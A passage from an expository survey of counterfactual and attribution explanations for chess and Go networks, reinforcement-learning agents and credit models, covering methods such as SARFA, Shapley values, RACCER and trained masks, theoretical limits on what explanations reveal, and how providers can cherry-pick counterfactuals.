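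|v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6

Computing the left side takes only one quick run of the tested network, because the examiner has already evaluated s. This check eliminated more than 99% of candidates without losing any that qualified. In one set of tests on KataGo's own network, the search ran the network about 44,600 times on average and the examiner only 299 times, which made the search 125 times as fast as brute force.

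Heuristic searches also skip candidates, but without a proof that the skipped ones don't matter. A program might keep only the most promising one-square changes and extend those to two squares. It would miss pairs of edits that help only in combination, like the two missing pawns in the earlier example, so it returns a weak counterfactual.

Hammersborg and Strümke attached a small network to a chess network to choose which pieces the chess network receives. For each entry in the 12 piece planes, the small network computes a probability of keeping it, and a random draw turns that probability into a 1 or a 0. The resulting mask deletes the entries marked 0. A step from 0 to 1 has no useful slope, so training uses a straight-through estimator, which applies the hard step when computing the output but treats it as a smooth function when adjusting the probabilities. A penalty on the number of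 entries kept pushes the mask to delete as much as possible.

The chess network then has no access to anything the mask deletes. But training a large chess network with a mask from scratch would take millions of games, so Hammersborg and Strümke instead trained a new network, with the mask attached, to imitate the original's move probabilities. The guarantee therefore applies only to the imitation, and the original may use pieces that the imitation doesn't need. Their masks only remove pieces, but their related method, concept backpropagation, also has a mask that adds them.

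A fourth option is to train a generator that produces a changed input directly. Researchers developed such generators mainly for agents that play Atari video games, where the input is an image. One of them, GANterfactual-RL, treats the task as translation and learns to turn a state in which the agent chooses one action into a similar state in which it chooses another. Once trained, it produces a changed input immediately, but nothing guarantees that this input is valid or follows the rules.

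### When the model acts over time

A chess network's move belongs to a longer plan, and each position arises from the one before. In *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue that methods built for single predictions don't carry over to agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards). They propose that a counterfactual could change the agent's goal, its preference between objectives such as speed and safety, an outside event, or a social expectation, as well as features of the current state. The outcome could be an action, a plan, or a whole policy, meaning the agent's general way of choosing actions.

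They also revised seven criteria for judging counterfactuals:

| Criterion | For a single prediction | For an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | The output changes as requested | The agent chooses the requested action, plan or policy |
| Proximity | The features are similar | The states are also few actions apart |
| Actionability | The person can change these features | The environment's rules may fix some features too |
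| Sparsity | Few features change | Changing a goal may cost more than changing a feature |
| Plausibility | The input resembles the training data | Researchers must first define which states are realistic |
| Causality | Linked features change together | The environment's own actions keep them linked |
| Recourse | Steps lead from the original to the counterfactual | Every step must be an action the environment allows |

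Plausibility needs a new definition because an agent learns from its own experience instead of a fixed dataset. Gajcin and Dusparic suggest letting the agent act and collecting the states it visits, though this would miss states the agent would visit only if it had a different goal.

Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate proximity with a chess position. FACE, the method that builds paths through real examples, searched for a similar position in which moving a piece from c4 to c8 would be best. It found one that closely resembled the original, but a player could not reach it. They conclude that this position gives the user no advice they can act on.

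Their own method, which Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, describe, searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from the state x to one where the agent chooses the desired action a′. It minimises

α · R(x, A) + β · F(x, A) + γ · S(x, A, a′)

R, for reachability, is the number of actions in the sequence. F, for fidelity, is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions. S, for stochastic certainty, is 1 minus the probability that the agent chooses a′ at the end, given that chance events may intervene. Lower values of R, F and S are better. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each term.

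RACCER builds a tree of possible futures with x at the root. It repeatedly picks a promising branch, tries every action there, scores the resulting states and passes the scores back towards the root. To estimate S, it replays each sequence several times and counts how often the agent ends up choosing a′. After a fixed number of rounds, it discards the states where the agent doesn't choose a′ and returns the best of the rest, though a better one may exist outside the tree.

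Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on two small grid games. In one, an agent on a 5 × 5 board has to shoot a dragon from the same row or column, with nothing in between. Trees and walls can grow back, so a clear line of fire may close before the agent gets there. They compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL:

| Dragon game, fully trained agent | RACCER | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 75.4% | 100% |
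| Valid answers | 100% | 58% |
| Realistic answers | 100% | 76% |

RACCER found no counterfactual for 123 of 500 requests, but in 80 of those the agent would never have chosen the requested action. It scored far better than GANterfactual-RL on reachability, fidelity and certainty. Those scores are weaker evidence, because RACCER searches for these properties, and any GANterfactual-RL state missing from a tree of limited depth received the worst possible score.

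In a study with 121 participants, people who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals predicted the agent's actions correctly 76.19% of the time, compared with 70.94% for those who had seen GANterfactual-RL's. They were no better at choosing which of two agents suited a stated preference, with 53.17% correct compared with 58.62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In chess, a search through play would face a much larger tree. With 35 legal moves per turn, eight half-moves produce more than two trillion sequences, while a position has 768 one-square edits. Chess involves no chance, so the uncertainty would come from the opponent, and S would depend on how the designer models the opponent's replies.

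### Graphs and sentences

Other discrete inputs raise the same problems to different degrees. In a graph, such as a molecule drawn as atoms and bonds, the basic edits add or remove a node or a link. A graph with 20 nodes has 190 pairs that an edit could connect or disconnect. Some edits also produce invalid molecules, much as some produce illegal board positions, because a carbon atom can't form five ordinary bonds.

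Researchers usually edit a sentence by inserting, deleting or replacing a word. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, a ten-word sentence has about 200,000 one-word replacements, far more than a chessboard's 768 edits. Lan and colleagues give the example of changing "terrible acting" to "awful acting" in a film review, which keeps the meaning. Changing "terrible" to "superb" also replaces only one word, but it reverses the review. Researchers already have synonyms to use as harmless replacements for words. Lan and colleagues found no equivalent for Go stones, so they only added stones and never replaced them.

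## What does removing pieces or stones explain?

To gauge what a knight contributes, a chess player can picture the board without it. A computer can do this for every piece in turn: remove it, evaluate the position again, record how much the evaluation changed, and put the piece back. This produces an attribution, with one score per piece. Stockfish, a free chess program far stronger than any human, has printed such scores on request since a developer added the method in June 2021, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021).

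A counterfactual search also removes pieces or stones, but it looks for the nearest board where the predicted result changes. Deletion methods score even the removals that leave that result the same. Suppose a program puts White ahead by the equivalent of nine pawns, and by six without White's knight. The knight scores three, although White is winning on both boards. The scores therefore cover every piece, but they don't show which change, or combination of changes, would stop White from winning.

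### Scoring one piece at a time

In *PAWN*, Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) used Stockfish 17 to compute about 12 million of these scores from grandmasters' games. They could not compute about 1% of the scores, partly because some removals produce illegal positions. The typical knight was worth 3.29 pawns and the typical bishop 3.54, close to the values players use. But a rook was worth only 3.77 pawns and a queen 5.14, while players usually count them as 5 and at least 9. Tang and colleagues suspect this is because recent versions of Stockfish tie their evaluation to the chances of winning. A side that has lost a knight will probably lose anyway, so losing a queen instead can't reduce its chances much further. If so, the scores partly reflect the scale of Stockfish's output.

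For checkmate, deletion scores and counterfactuals are nearly the same. In *Check Mate*, Mücke and Pfahler (2022) collected 30 million positions and, in each checkmate, marked every piece whose removal would end the mate. They trained a network to label positions as "no check", "check" or "checkmate", which it did with 99% accuracy, and applied several attribution methods to it.

In one of the mates, a black queen attacks the white king. A black pawn guards one of the king's escape squares and a white pawn occupies another. Gradient methods highlighted the king and the queen but gave both pawns low scores, although the mate depends on them. Deletion scores matched the marked pieces much better. On a scale where 0 means perfect correlation, their distance from the marks was 0.05, compared with 0.28 to 0.53 for the gradient methods. Mücke and Pfahler had used deletion to mark the pieces, so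 this is weak evidence about which method is better in general. It does suggest that the network mostly follows the rules of checkmate even when a piece is missing.

### Explaining one move

A player may also want to know why a program chose one move over the others. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) discusses a position in which Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 (Bb6), attacking both Black's queen and rook. The move works because a white knight on a4 protects the bishop.

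White's queen plays no part in this, but removing it makes all of White's moves worse. A 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues scores a piece by how much removing it lowers the value of the chosen move, so it marks the queen as important. Removing a black pawn on c6 doesn't affect Bb6 but improves another move, Bb4. Another 2018 method, by Greydanus and colleagues, measures changes in the value of the position or in the probabilities of all the moves, so it can mark both the queen and the pawn as important.

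Puri and colleagues designed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution) to avoid both mistakes. Let Q(s, a) be the value the program gives to move a in position s, let â be the chosen move, and let s′ be the position after a removal. SARFA considers only moves that are legal in both positions, and computes the score as follows:

1. Turn the values into shares that add up to 1, using a formula called a softmax: P(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)), where the sum runs over all moves b.
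2. Compute the drop in the chosen move's share, Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â).
3. Leave out â and compute the shares of the other moves among themselves, before and after the removal. Measure how far they shifted with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ p′ ln(p′/p), where p is a move's share before and p′ its share after. D is 0 if nothing shifted.
4. Convert D into a similarity, K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 if nothing shifted and approaches 0 as D grows.
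5. Take the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp/(K + Δp), which is low if either K or Δp is low.

The following invented values show how this works with only three moves:

| Position | Bb6 | Bb4 | Third move | Share of Bb6 | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 0 | 3 | 0.88 | |
| Without White's queen | 1 | −4 | −1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Without the a4 knight | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| Without the c6 pawn | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.27 |

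Without the queen, all three values fall by 4, so the shares stay the same and the queen scores 0. Iyer and colleagues' method would give it 4, nearly as much as the knight's 5. SARFA still gives the pawn a modest score, because the shares must add up to 1 and a higher value for Bb4 reduces Bb6's share. K only reduces the pawn's score from 0.35 to 0.27. Only removing the knight changes the preferred move, so only that board is a counterfactual.

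### Do the maps help players?

Puri and colleagues turned the scores into saliency maps, pictures of the board that highlight the squares with high scores. They gave 15 puzzles to 40 experienced players, showing each puzzle either without a map or with a map from one of three methods:

| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
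| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

Players with either of the older maps solved fewer puzzles than players with no map. Puri and colleagues observed that the maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method often confused people by highlighting pieces unrelated to the solution. Puri and colleagues also describe Iyer and colleagues' maps as "marginally better" than none, but those maps have by far the worst results in the table. Swapping the two older methods' results wouldn't remove the contradiction, since both are below the 56.67% for players with no map.

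The SARFA maps in this study highlight the pieces involved in the winning move, so they work as hints. The study shows that the maps help people find good moves, but not that players understood the program any better. In a second test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA ranked an important piece above an unimportant one about 92% of the time. This measures agreement with the experts, who may choose the move for different reasons than the program does. The version of Stockfish in these tests evaluated positions with hand-written rules, so the results provide little evidence about learned concepts, though Puri and colleagues did include some examples from neural networks, such as the Go program MiniGo.

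Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers used saliency maps for game-playing agents and found that their explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They proposed using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing these with counterfactual changes to the game. For example, a map that highlights the a4 knight suggests that the program plays Bb6 because the knight protects the bishop. If so, the program should still play Bb6 when a different piece protects the bishop. The map alone can't show whether this is the reason, because it would look the same if the knight mattered for another one.

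SARFA also can't score an empty square, because there is nothing on it to remove. The back-rank mate depends on the six empty squares between the white rook and e8, but a player would learn this only by adding a piece to one of them.

### Averaging over many removals

Removing one piece at a time can also mislead when one piece can substitute for another. If White can win with either of two rooks, removing one barely changes the evaluation, so both get low scores even though White needs at least one of them.

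Spinnato, in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025), deals with this by removing pieces in all combinations. The method uses Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a group's earnings among its members. Imagine setting up the position by adding pieces one at a time to a board with only the two kings. A piece's Shapley value is the average change in the evaluation when that piece arrives, over all possible orders:

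φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [f(S with i) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of pieces other than kings, f is White's chance of winning, and the sum runs over every set S of pieces that doesn't contain piece i. The fraction is the share of orderings of the pieces in which exactly those in S come before i.

Spinnato's example has white rooks on e3 and e4 against a black queen, with White to move. Stockfish's evaluations, converted into White's chance of winning, were:

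| Pieces besides the kings | White's chance |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Rook e3 | 98% |
| Rook e4 | 98.3% |
| Both rooks | 99.7% |
| Queen | 1.7% |
| Queen and rook e3 | 28.3% |
| Queen and rook e4 | 27.7% |
| All three | 50% |

Three pieces can be added to the board in six orders. The e3 rook comes first in two of them and adds 48 points each time. It comes last in another two and adds 22.3 each time. In one of the remaining orders it comes after only the other rook and adds 1.4, and in the other it comes after only the queen and adds 26.6. Its average over the six orders is 28 points. The other rook also gets 28 and the queen gets −56, so the scores add up to the difference between the full board and the bare kings, which is zero here. Scores from single removals don't generally add up this way.

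But more than half of the e3 rook's 28 points come from orders in which it is added to a board with only the two kings, which has little bearing on the actual position. Spinnato warns that a piece's score is not the change that removing it would cause. Removing this rook causes a change of 22.3 points.

The method also has to assign a value to every board with missing pieces, including illegal positions. Spinnato never removes the kings, so they get no score. If removing pieces makes a position illegal, the program gives the move to the other side, and if the position is still illegal, it assigns a 50% chance.

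These rules can affect the explanation. In one of Spinnato's examples, a white pawn on f4 gets a score that favours Black, because White would have checkmate without it. The pawn stands between White's rook and Black's king, and it is White's turn. Removing only the pawn would leave Black's king in check on White's turn, which is illegal, so the program switches the turn to Black, who is then in checkmate. At least part of the pawn's bad score therefore depends on the change of turn as well as the missing pawn.

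Each additional piece doubles the number of boards. Spinnato puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces besides the kings, or 16,384 boards, which took around five minutes. The starting position has 30 such pieces and would need about a billion boards.

### Interactions between Go stones

A Shapley value gives each piece one number, which can't show whether the piece acts alone or together with others. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game*, instead scored groups of stones in the value network of KataGo. They measured White's advantage as v = ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the network's estimate of White's chance of winning. The interaction of a set of stones S is

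I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, and v(T) is the advantage when only the stones in T remain out of those being studied. For two stones A and B, this is v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither), or the effect of having both beyond what each adds alone. Zhou and colleagues call it an AND interaction, because it takes effect only when all the stones in the set are present.

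Spinnato's two rooks show why AND interactions aren't enough. Without the queen, the same calculation on White's chances gives 99.7 − 98 − 98.3 + 50 = −46.6 points. The result is negative because either rook can win alone and the second adds almost nothing, not because the rooks hinder each other. An OR interaction describes this more simply, as a gain of about 48 points if at least one rook is present. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the network's output into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that minimised the total strength of all interactions. This favours a short description, but the network doesn't necessarily compute its output that way.

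To keep the number of boards manageable, Zhou and colleagues studied ten stones at a time, five of each colour, and left the others in place. This gives 1,024 boards per position. Boards with many more stones of one colour caused a problem like the one with the undervalued queen. Such boards were rare in training, and the network's output levelled off on them, which produced spurious interactions among many stones. The researchers reduced these interactions by subtracting a correction that depends on the difference in the number of stones between the two colours.

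After the correction, more than 90% of the interactions were weak, and about 100 to 250 were usually enough to explain a position. Zhou and colleagues plotted the network's outputs for all 1,024 boards of a position against the sums of the interactions, and the two matched closely. They gave no overall figure for the error.

The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the published formula adds up all the interactions, not just the strong ones, and that sum equals the network's output by construction, apart from small adjustments. Zhou and colleagues allowed adjustments of up to 0.38 to absorb noise, which is enough to move an even position from 50% to 59%. The finding that most interactions are weak is more informative, but even 100 interactions are a lot for ten stones.

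Professional players then examined groups of stones that recurred in many interactions. Some results made sense to them, such as a low score for a white stone they considered a wasted move, but others didn't. In one game, they couldn't explain why the method scored one group of three stones as good for White and another group as good for Black when the groups shared two stones. Zhou and colleagues hope that such cases contain knowledge that people lack, but the scores could also come from the network's behaviour on unnatural boards. The study didn't test whether players improved by learning these shapes.

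### Training a network to work without some pieces

Hammersborg and Strümke's point that a single edit can change a position's whole character is also an objection to all of these scores, because it makes one piece's contribution hard to isolate. They show two positions that differ only in where one black pawn stands. In one, a group of pieces is mostly inactive, while in the other the same group threatens checkmate on the next move. The difference in evaluation depends on the pawn and the group together.

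Their alternative is the trained mask described in the previous section, which measures a piece's importance by the probability of keeping it. The chess network trains together with the mask, so it adapts to incomplete boards during training, whereas deletion methods remove pieces only after an ordinary network has been trained.

The mask guarantees that the network never receives a hidden piece, but the network may still be able to infer where that piece is from the others. In a puzzle where White had to checkmate in one move, the mask gave low importance to Black's king. Hammersborg and Strümke suggest that the king stood on such a common square that the network could infer its location. When they moved it to a less usual square, its importance rose considerably. They acknowledge that the mask may be obscuring information more than removing it. The mask is also computed from the full board,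 so the selection of visible pieces could itself carry information about the hidden ones.

In another puzzle, the mask gave very low importance to the bishop that had to make the winning move, and the network apparently missed the solution. The maps also cover all possible moves at once, so pieces that matter for one move can obscure those that matter for another.

The main limitation is still that the masked network only imitates the original. Hammersborg and Strümke trained the imitation on positions from about two million games and rewarded it for using few pieces, which the original's training did not do. The map therefore shows which pieces are enough to imitate the original, not which ones the original uses.

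## What does one counterfactual reveal about the rest of the model?

Suppose a model accepts or rejects inputs with three yes-or-no features. We can write each input as three digits, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that 111 has all three features. The model may have learned the concept "all three are true" or the concept "an odd number are true":

| Input | All three true | Odd number true |
|---|---|---|
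| 111 | accept | accept |
| 011, 101, 110 | reject | reject |
| 100, 010, 001 | reject | accept |
| 000 | reject | reject |

Both rules accept 111, and under both, its closest counterfactuals are 011, 101 and 110, each one edit away. The rules disagree only on inputs two edits away from 111, such as 100. Someone who receives all three counterfactuals, with a proof that nothing is closer, therefore still can't tell which rule the model has learned.

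There are 256 ways to label the eight inputs, and 128 of them accept 111. The counterfactual 011 reduces these to 64, which include a rule that checks only the first feature. All three counterfactuals together leave 16, one for each way of labelling the other four inputs.

Explaining 000 instead could determine all eight labels. Under "all three true", the closest counterfactual to 000 is 111, three edits away. If a proof shows that nothing is closer, the model must also reject the six inputs in between. How much a counterfactual reveals therefore depends on which case it explains and on whether it is proved to be the closest.

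### What an explanation rules out

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) developed a general theory of what one counterfactual reveals about the rest of the model, for numerical inputs, in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, first posted in August 2025 and revised in November 2026.

The theory starts from a class F, which contains every function that the recipient of the explanation thinks the model could be, such as all decision trees. Let f be the actual model, x₀ the input and E(f, x₀) its explanation. Two smaller sets follow:

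- F_predict contains the functions g in F with the right prediction, g(x₀) = f(x₀).
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict that also fit the explanation, E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀). If an input can have several valid explanations, a function fits when the given explanation would be valid for it.

In the three-feature example, F_predict has 128 members, and F_explain has 64 after the single counterfactual 011.

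Almost any explanation excludes some function, so Günther and colleagues set a stricter standard. They call an explanation informative if, with positive probability over a random sample of n inputs, the functions in F_explain can produce fewer patterns of outputs on the sample than the functions in F_predict. If both sets can produce the same patterns with probability 1, the explanation is uninformative, because the recipient can rule out no more behaviour on the sample than before.

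This condition is easy to meet, because an explanation only has to restrict the model's behaviour in a tiny region around one input. Günther and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for usefulness. Whether an explanation meets it also depends on what the recipient already knows, since no explanation is informative to someone who knows the whole function.

### Which counterfactuals are informative?

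The theorem on counterfactuals has three parts. It assumes that random inputs can fall anywhere in the space and that the sign of the model's score determines the label.

**Weak counterfactuals are uninformative for rich classes.** This holds if F contains all trees of any depth, all continuous functions or all differentiable functions. Functions in these classes can take any chosen values at any finite number of points. The chance that a random sample includes exactly the counterfactual is zero, so any outputs that were possible on the sample before the explanation are still possible after it. For example, if a loan applicant learns that an income of $40,000 would have been enough, this fixes the output only at that point, and F still contains functions that predict a refusal at $40,001.

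Searching for the closest counterfactual one feature at a time doesn't help either, because it certifies only points on a few lines through the original input, and a random sample misses those lines too.

Weak counterfactuals are informative for some simpler classes of model, such as decision trees of limited depth. A tree that makes only one test, on income, and refuses an applicant who earns $30,000 could still grant a loan at $20,000. Once the applicant learns that the tree grants a loan at $40,000, a grant at $20,000 is impossible, because switching from grant to refuse and back to grant takes two tests. The general proof uses the fact that a tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves. It constructs a sample that can only be fitted by using every leaf, so fitting the counterfactual as well would take one more.

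Weak counterfactuals are also informative if the explanation includes their score, s, and the function's score changes by at most a known amount L per unit of distance (the function is L-Lipschitz). Every input within a distance of s/L of the counterfactual then has the same label. The loan score from earlier changes by at most about 2.24 per $10,000, so anyone within about $2,200 of a counterfactual with a score of 0.5 also gets a loan. Counterfactuals farther from the decision boundary are better for this purpose, because the closest counterfactual lies on the boundary, where the score and the guaranteed distance are both 0.

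**Strong counterfactuals are informative even for rich classes.** Every input closer to x₀ than a strong counterfactual has the same label as x₀. This rules out any function that gives a different label to an input in that region, where a random sample may also fall. Under straight-line distance, the loan applicant's closest counterfactual is $8,000 more income and $4,000 less debt, about $8,900 away. The bank's model must therefore refuse everyone closer to the applicant than that.

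That region surrounds the applicant, not the counterfactual. Someone who reduces their debt by $4,000 but raises their income by $9,000 instead of $8,000 is outside it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee them a loan.

Günther and colleagues write that all practical methods produce weak counterfactuals. This is fair for most large networks, but the exact methods described earlier prove closeness for tree ensembles and small networks.

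### Do more explanations help?

Another of their theorems extends the negative results to any finite number of explanations. A thousand weak counterfactuals for a thousand inputs fix at most two thousand of the model's outputs. A sufficiently flexible function can match all of them and still behave in any way on a new random sample.

This standard is so demanding that a thousand ordinary test results would fail it too, because each fixes the output at only one point. People trust tests anyway because they assume that a model treats similar inputs similarly, or because they accept statistical evidence. The theorem shows that weak counterfactuals can't replace such assumptions, but it doesn't show that weak counterfactuals are worse than other observations of the model. Günther and colleagues note that their framework covers only functions that a recipient can exclude with certainty, and they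 leave arguments based on high probability to future research.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) warns that people tend to generalise a counterfactual to unseen and possibly unrelated cases, which can make them overconfident.

### The same question on a chessboard

The theorems cover numerical inputs, where a random sample never includes the counterfactual itself. A chessboard has a finite number of positions, so the result changes. The following calculation is not from Günther and colleagues' paper.

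Suppose a network answers yes or no for every chess board, and any pattern of answers is possible. Each of the 64 squares has 13 possible contents, so there are 13⁶⁴ boards (about 2 × 10⁷¹), including illegal ones. A random sample is very unlikely to include the counterfactual board, so even a weak counterfactual is technically informative. But it gives the answer for only one more board and leaves the rest open.

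A strong counterfactual also fixes the labels of all the boards closer to the original. Using the earlier counts of changed boards, the number of neighbours it certifies is:

| Distance of the strong counterfactual | Neighbours certified |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 768 |
| 3 | 291,072 |
| 4 | 72,286,464 |

These are upper limits, because a search that permits only legal changes checks fewer boards. At distance 3, the certified neighbours make up about 1.5 in 10⁶⁶ of all boards. Even if all were legal, they would make up only about 6 in 10⁴⁰ of legal positions, by Tromp's estimate.

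In the back-rank mate from earlier, shown in the first row of the table, removing the pawn on g7 prevents the mate. One edit is the smallest possible change to a board, so proving that no closer counterfactual exists adds nothing. No counterfactual for this position can prove that the network also recognises the mirrored mate, which has Black's king on b8 and differs from the original on eight squares.

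The proof is therefore least informative for concepts that a single edit can remove, such as check. Explaining a position that lacks the concept may reveal more, as explaining 000 did. If the nearest checkmate to a quiet position is three edits away, a strong counterfactual shows that the network classifies none of the up to 291,072 boards one or two edits away as checkmate.

### Real networks are not arbitrary functions

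One reply to the negative theorems is that a trained network is very unlikely to be an arbitrary member of a rich class. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, studied small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, whose 128 combinations allow about 3 × 10³⁸ different functions.

They set the internal numbers of such networks at random 100 million times and recorded which functions resulted. To measure a function's complexity K, they wrote its 128 outputs as a string of 0s and 1s and computed how compressible the string was. The probability P of getting a function f followed a limit of the form

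P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK + b)

where a and b are constants, so complex functions were exponentially less likely than simple ones.

Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a random one of these does no better than guessing on the other half. The trained networks did much better when the target function was simple. Their bias toward simple functions weakened when their initial parameters came from a much wider range, which put them in a "chaotic regime". Those networks typically learned functions more complex than the target and made more mistakes on simple targets. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex targets.

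This bears on the choice between "all true" and "an odd number are true". With seven features, the first rule gives an extremely compressible string of 127 zeros and a single one, while the second gives a string that keeps switching between 0 and 1. Someone who sees only the closest counterfactuals of 111...1 therefore has some reason to favor "all true". That reason comes from knowledge about networks, since the counterfactuals fit both rules equally well. Training on enough examples of the odd-number rule could overcome the preference.

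The result suggests that the theorems describe a worse situation than people usually face, though it doesn't contradict them, because an unlikely function is still possible. But the networks were tiny, and even a network with a general bias toward simple functions can be irregular in places. A counterfactual search looks for the nearest place where the output switches, which may be one of those places. Adversarial examples show that image classifiers have such places very close to ordinary photographs, and Parmentier and Vidal found similar pockets in tree ensembles.

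Another reply is that an explanation can be useful without supporting any certain conclusion. Günther and colleagues agree that explanations can guide exploration and debugging, where an occasional wrong idea does little harm. From the counterfactuals of 111, a researcher might guess that the rule is "all three are true" and test this by running the model on 100. If the model accepts 100, the guess is wrong. If it rejects 100, the odd-number rule is wrong, and eight of the 16 labellings remain.

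### Acting on one counterfactual

Some people don't need to know about the rest of the model. Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, consider a driver who receives a quote for car insurance. The insurer recommends a change, such as buying a safer car, and states the premium that would follow. The driver compares the saving with the cost, then either makes the change or does nothing. Since the driver knows both premiums, this choice can't leave them worse off than before. Vo and colleagues also prove that the insurer can lead the driver to make any change that wouldn't harm the driver by choosing a suitable recommendation of this kind.

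A simplified copy of the insurer's model might exaggerate how much a change would lower the premium, and the driver could then spend more on the change than it saves. A single counterfactual avoids this risk because its stated premium comes from the real model. That premium is guaranteed only if the driver makes exactly the recommended change and the insurer keeps using the same model.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, explain why those conditions often fail. They identify four assumptions behind this kind of advice:

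- **Changing a feature corresponds to an action.** Suppose a lender's model uses income and length of employment, and an applicant learns that $5,000 more income would be enough. Taking a better-paid job raises their income but reduces their length of employment, so the lender may refuse them again. Waiting for a raise increases both, so a smaller raise may be enough.
- **The training data show how to compare features.** One lender's data might make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year in the job, while another's make it $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same person different explanations.
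- **The rest of the person's life doesn't matter.** Staying in a job to qualify for a loan could mean giving up better health insurance elsewhere.
- **The model is stable, monotonic and has only two outcomes.** Lenders retrain their models, and they offer loans at different interest rates. The change that secures an expensive loan may be no guide to getting a cheap one.

A model is monotonic if going further in the direction a counterfactual recommends never hurts. Barocas and colleagues describe a model that is not monotonic, because it favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more. An applicant advised to stay longer in their job would be refused the loan if they waited too long.

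Of these assumptions, monotonicity matters most for learning about the model, because it lets one counterfactual cover many inputs. Suppose an applicant knows that more income or less debt never hurts an application under the bank's model. If the model grants a loan at an income of $40,000 and debts of $20,000, it must also grant one to everybody with at least that income and at most those debts. But one counterfactual can't show that the whole model behaves this way, so the applicant needs to know it beforehand.

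The problem of undisclosed features is harder to avoid. In the example with the new job, an explanation that mentions only income does not warn the applicant that changing jobs is risky. The applicant may not know that length of employment counts.

### Adding the region where an explanation holds

The provider could solve part of this problem by inspecting the model and reporting how far the explanation extends. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes reporting this on a short card written for the applicant. In its example, a decision tree trained on German credit data refuses a loan to someone without savings, and the counterfactual is to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks.

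According to the card, this remains valid for any larger amount, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other credits make no difference, but a change in job or in the number of dependants might. Similar applicants would get the same advice if they are under 26.5 years old, have no checking account and have less than 100 Deutschmarks in savings.

These statements describe two kinds of stability. A counterfactual is stable if every input in some box around it has the same label. It is stable around the input if the same change works for every input in some box around the original input. The paper shows that a counterfactual is uninformative if it has neither kind of stability and isn't guaranteed to be the closest one, but that either kind of stability is enough to make it informative. The box may be too small to be useful, but the card gives its size.

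According to the paper, a smooth model and an erratic one can produce the same counterfactual. The applicant therefore can't assume the bank's model is smooth, even if the bank says it would never use one erratic enough to need such a card.

For the back-rank mate, a region of this kind would cover the vast number of boards where Black's king stands on g8, g7 is empty and White doesn't attack g7. Re8 isn't mate on any of them, because the king can escape to g7. This rule is already part of the general concept. But to claim that a network follows it, someone must show that the network's output fits the rule on all those boards, which is far more work than finding the one board without the g7 pawn.

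### Many equally close answers

When many counterfactuals are equally close, as in the back-rank mate, what people conclude depends on which one they see. Someone who sees only the board without the g7 pawn may think the mate depends on pawns, while someone who sees only the board with the rook on a8 may think it depends on defenders.

A complete list of counterfactuals gives much more information than any one of them. If a researcher lists every one-square change that alters the network's output, all other one-square changes must leave it the same, so the list determines the output for all 768 neighbours.

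Recipients rarely get such a list, and different methods produce different counterfactuals. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten counterfactual algorithms on one person from an Australian credit dataset and finds that their explanations vary widely. A provider can exploit this variation. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) calls an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher under the provider's own criterion.

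They give the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whose loan application a model rejects. Two of the valid counterfactuals are:

| | Income | Gender | Job | Age | Features changed | Straight-line distance after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €28,000 | male | temporary | 30 | 2 | 1.044 |
| B | €26,000 | female | permanent | 31 | 3 | 1.025 |

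Counterfactual A reveals that gender can affect the decision, while counterfactual B does not. A is closer if distance is measured by the number of changed features, but B is closer by straight-line distance. A provider who looks at both before choosing a distance measure can pick straight-line distance and present B as the closest counterfactual.

Auditors would struggle to notice a provider steering its explanations away from sensitive features. Hinns and colleagues simulated a provider who claimed to change as few features as possible but secretly avoided changing sex, relationship and marital status. The explanations for the first ten people in the test data gave no sign of this. Among the first 100 people, eight received an explanation that changed more features than the best available one. Averages were also unreliable because the search method involved chance. In 25 of 100 paired runs,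 the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one.

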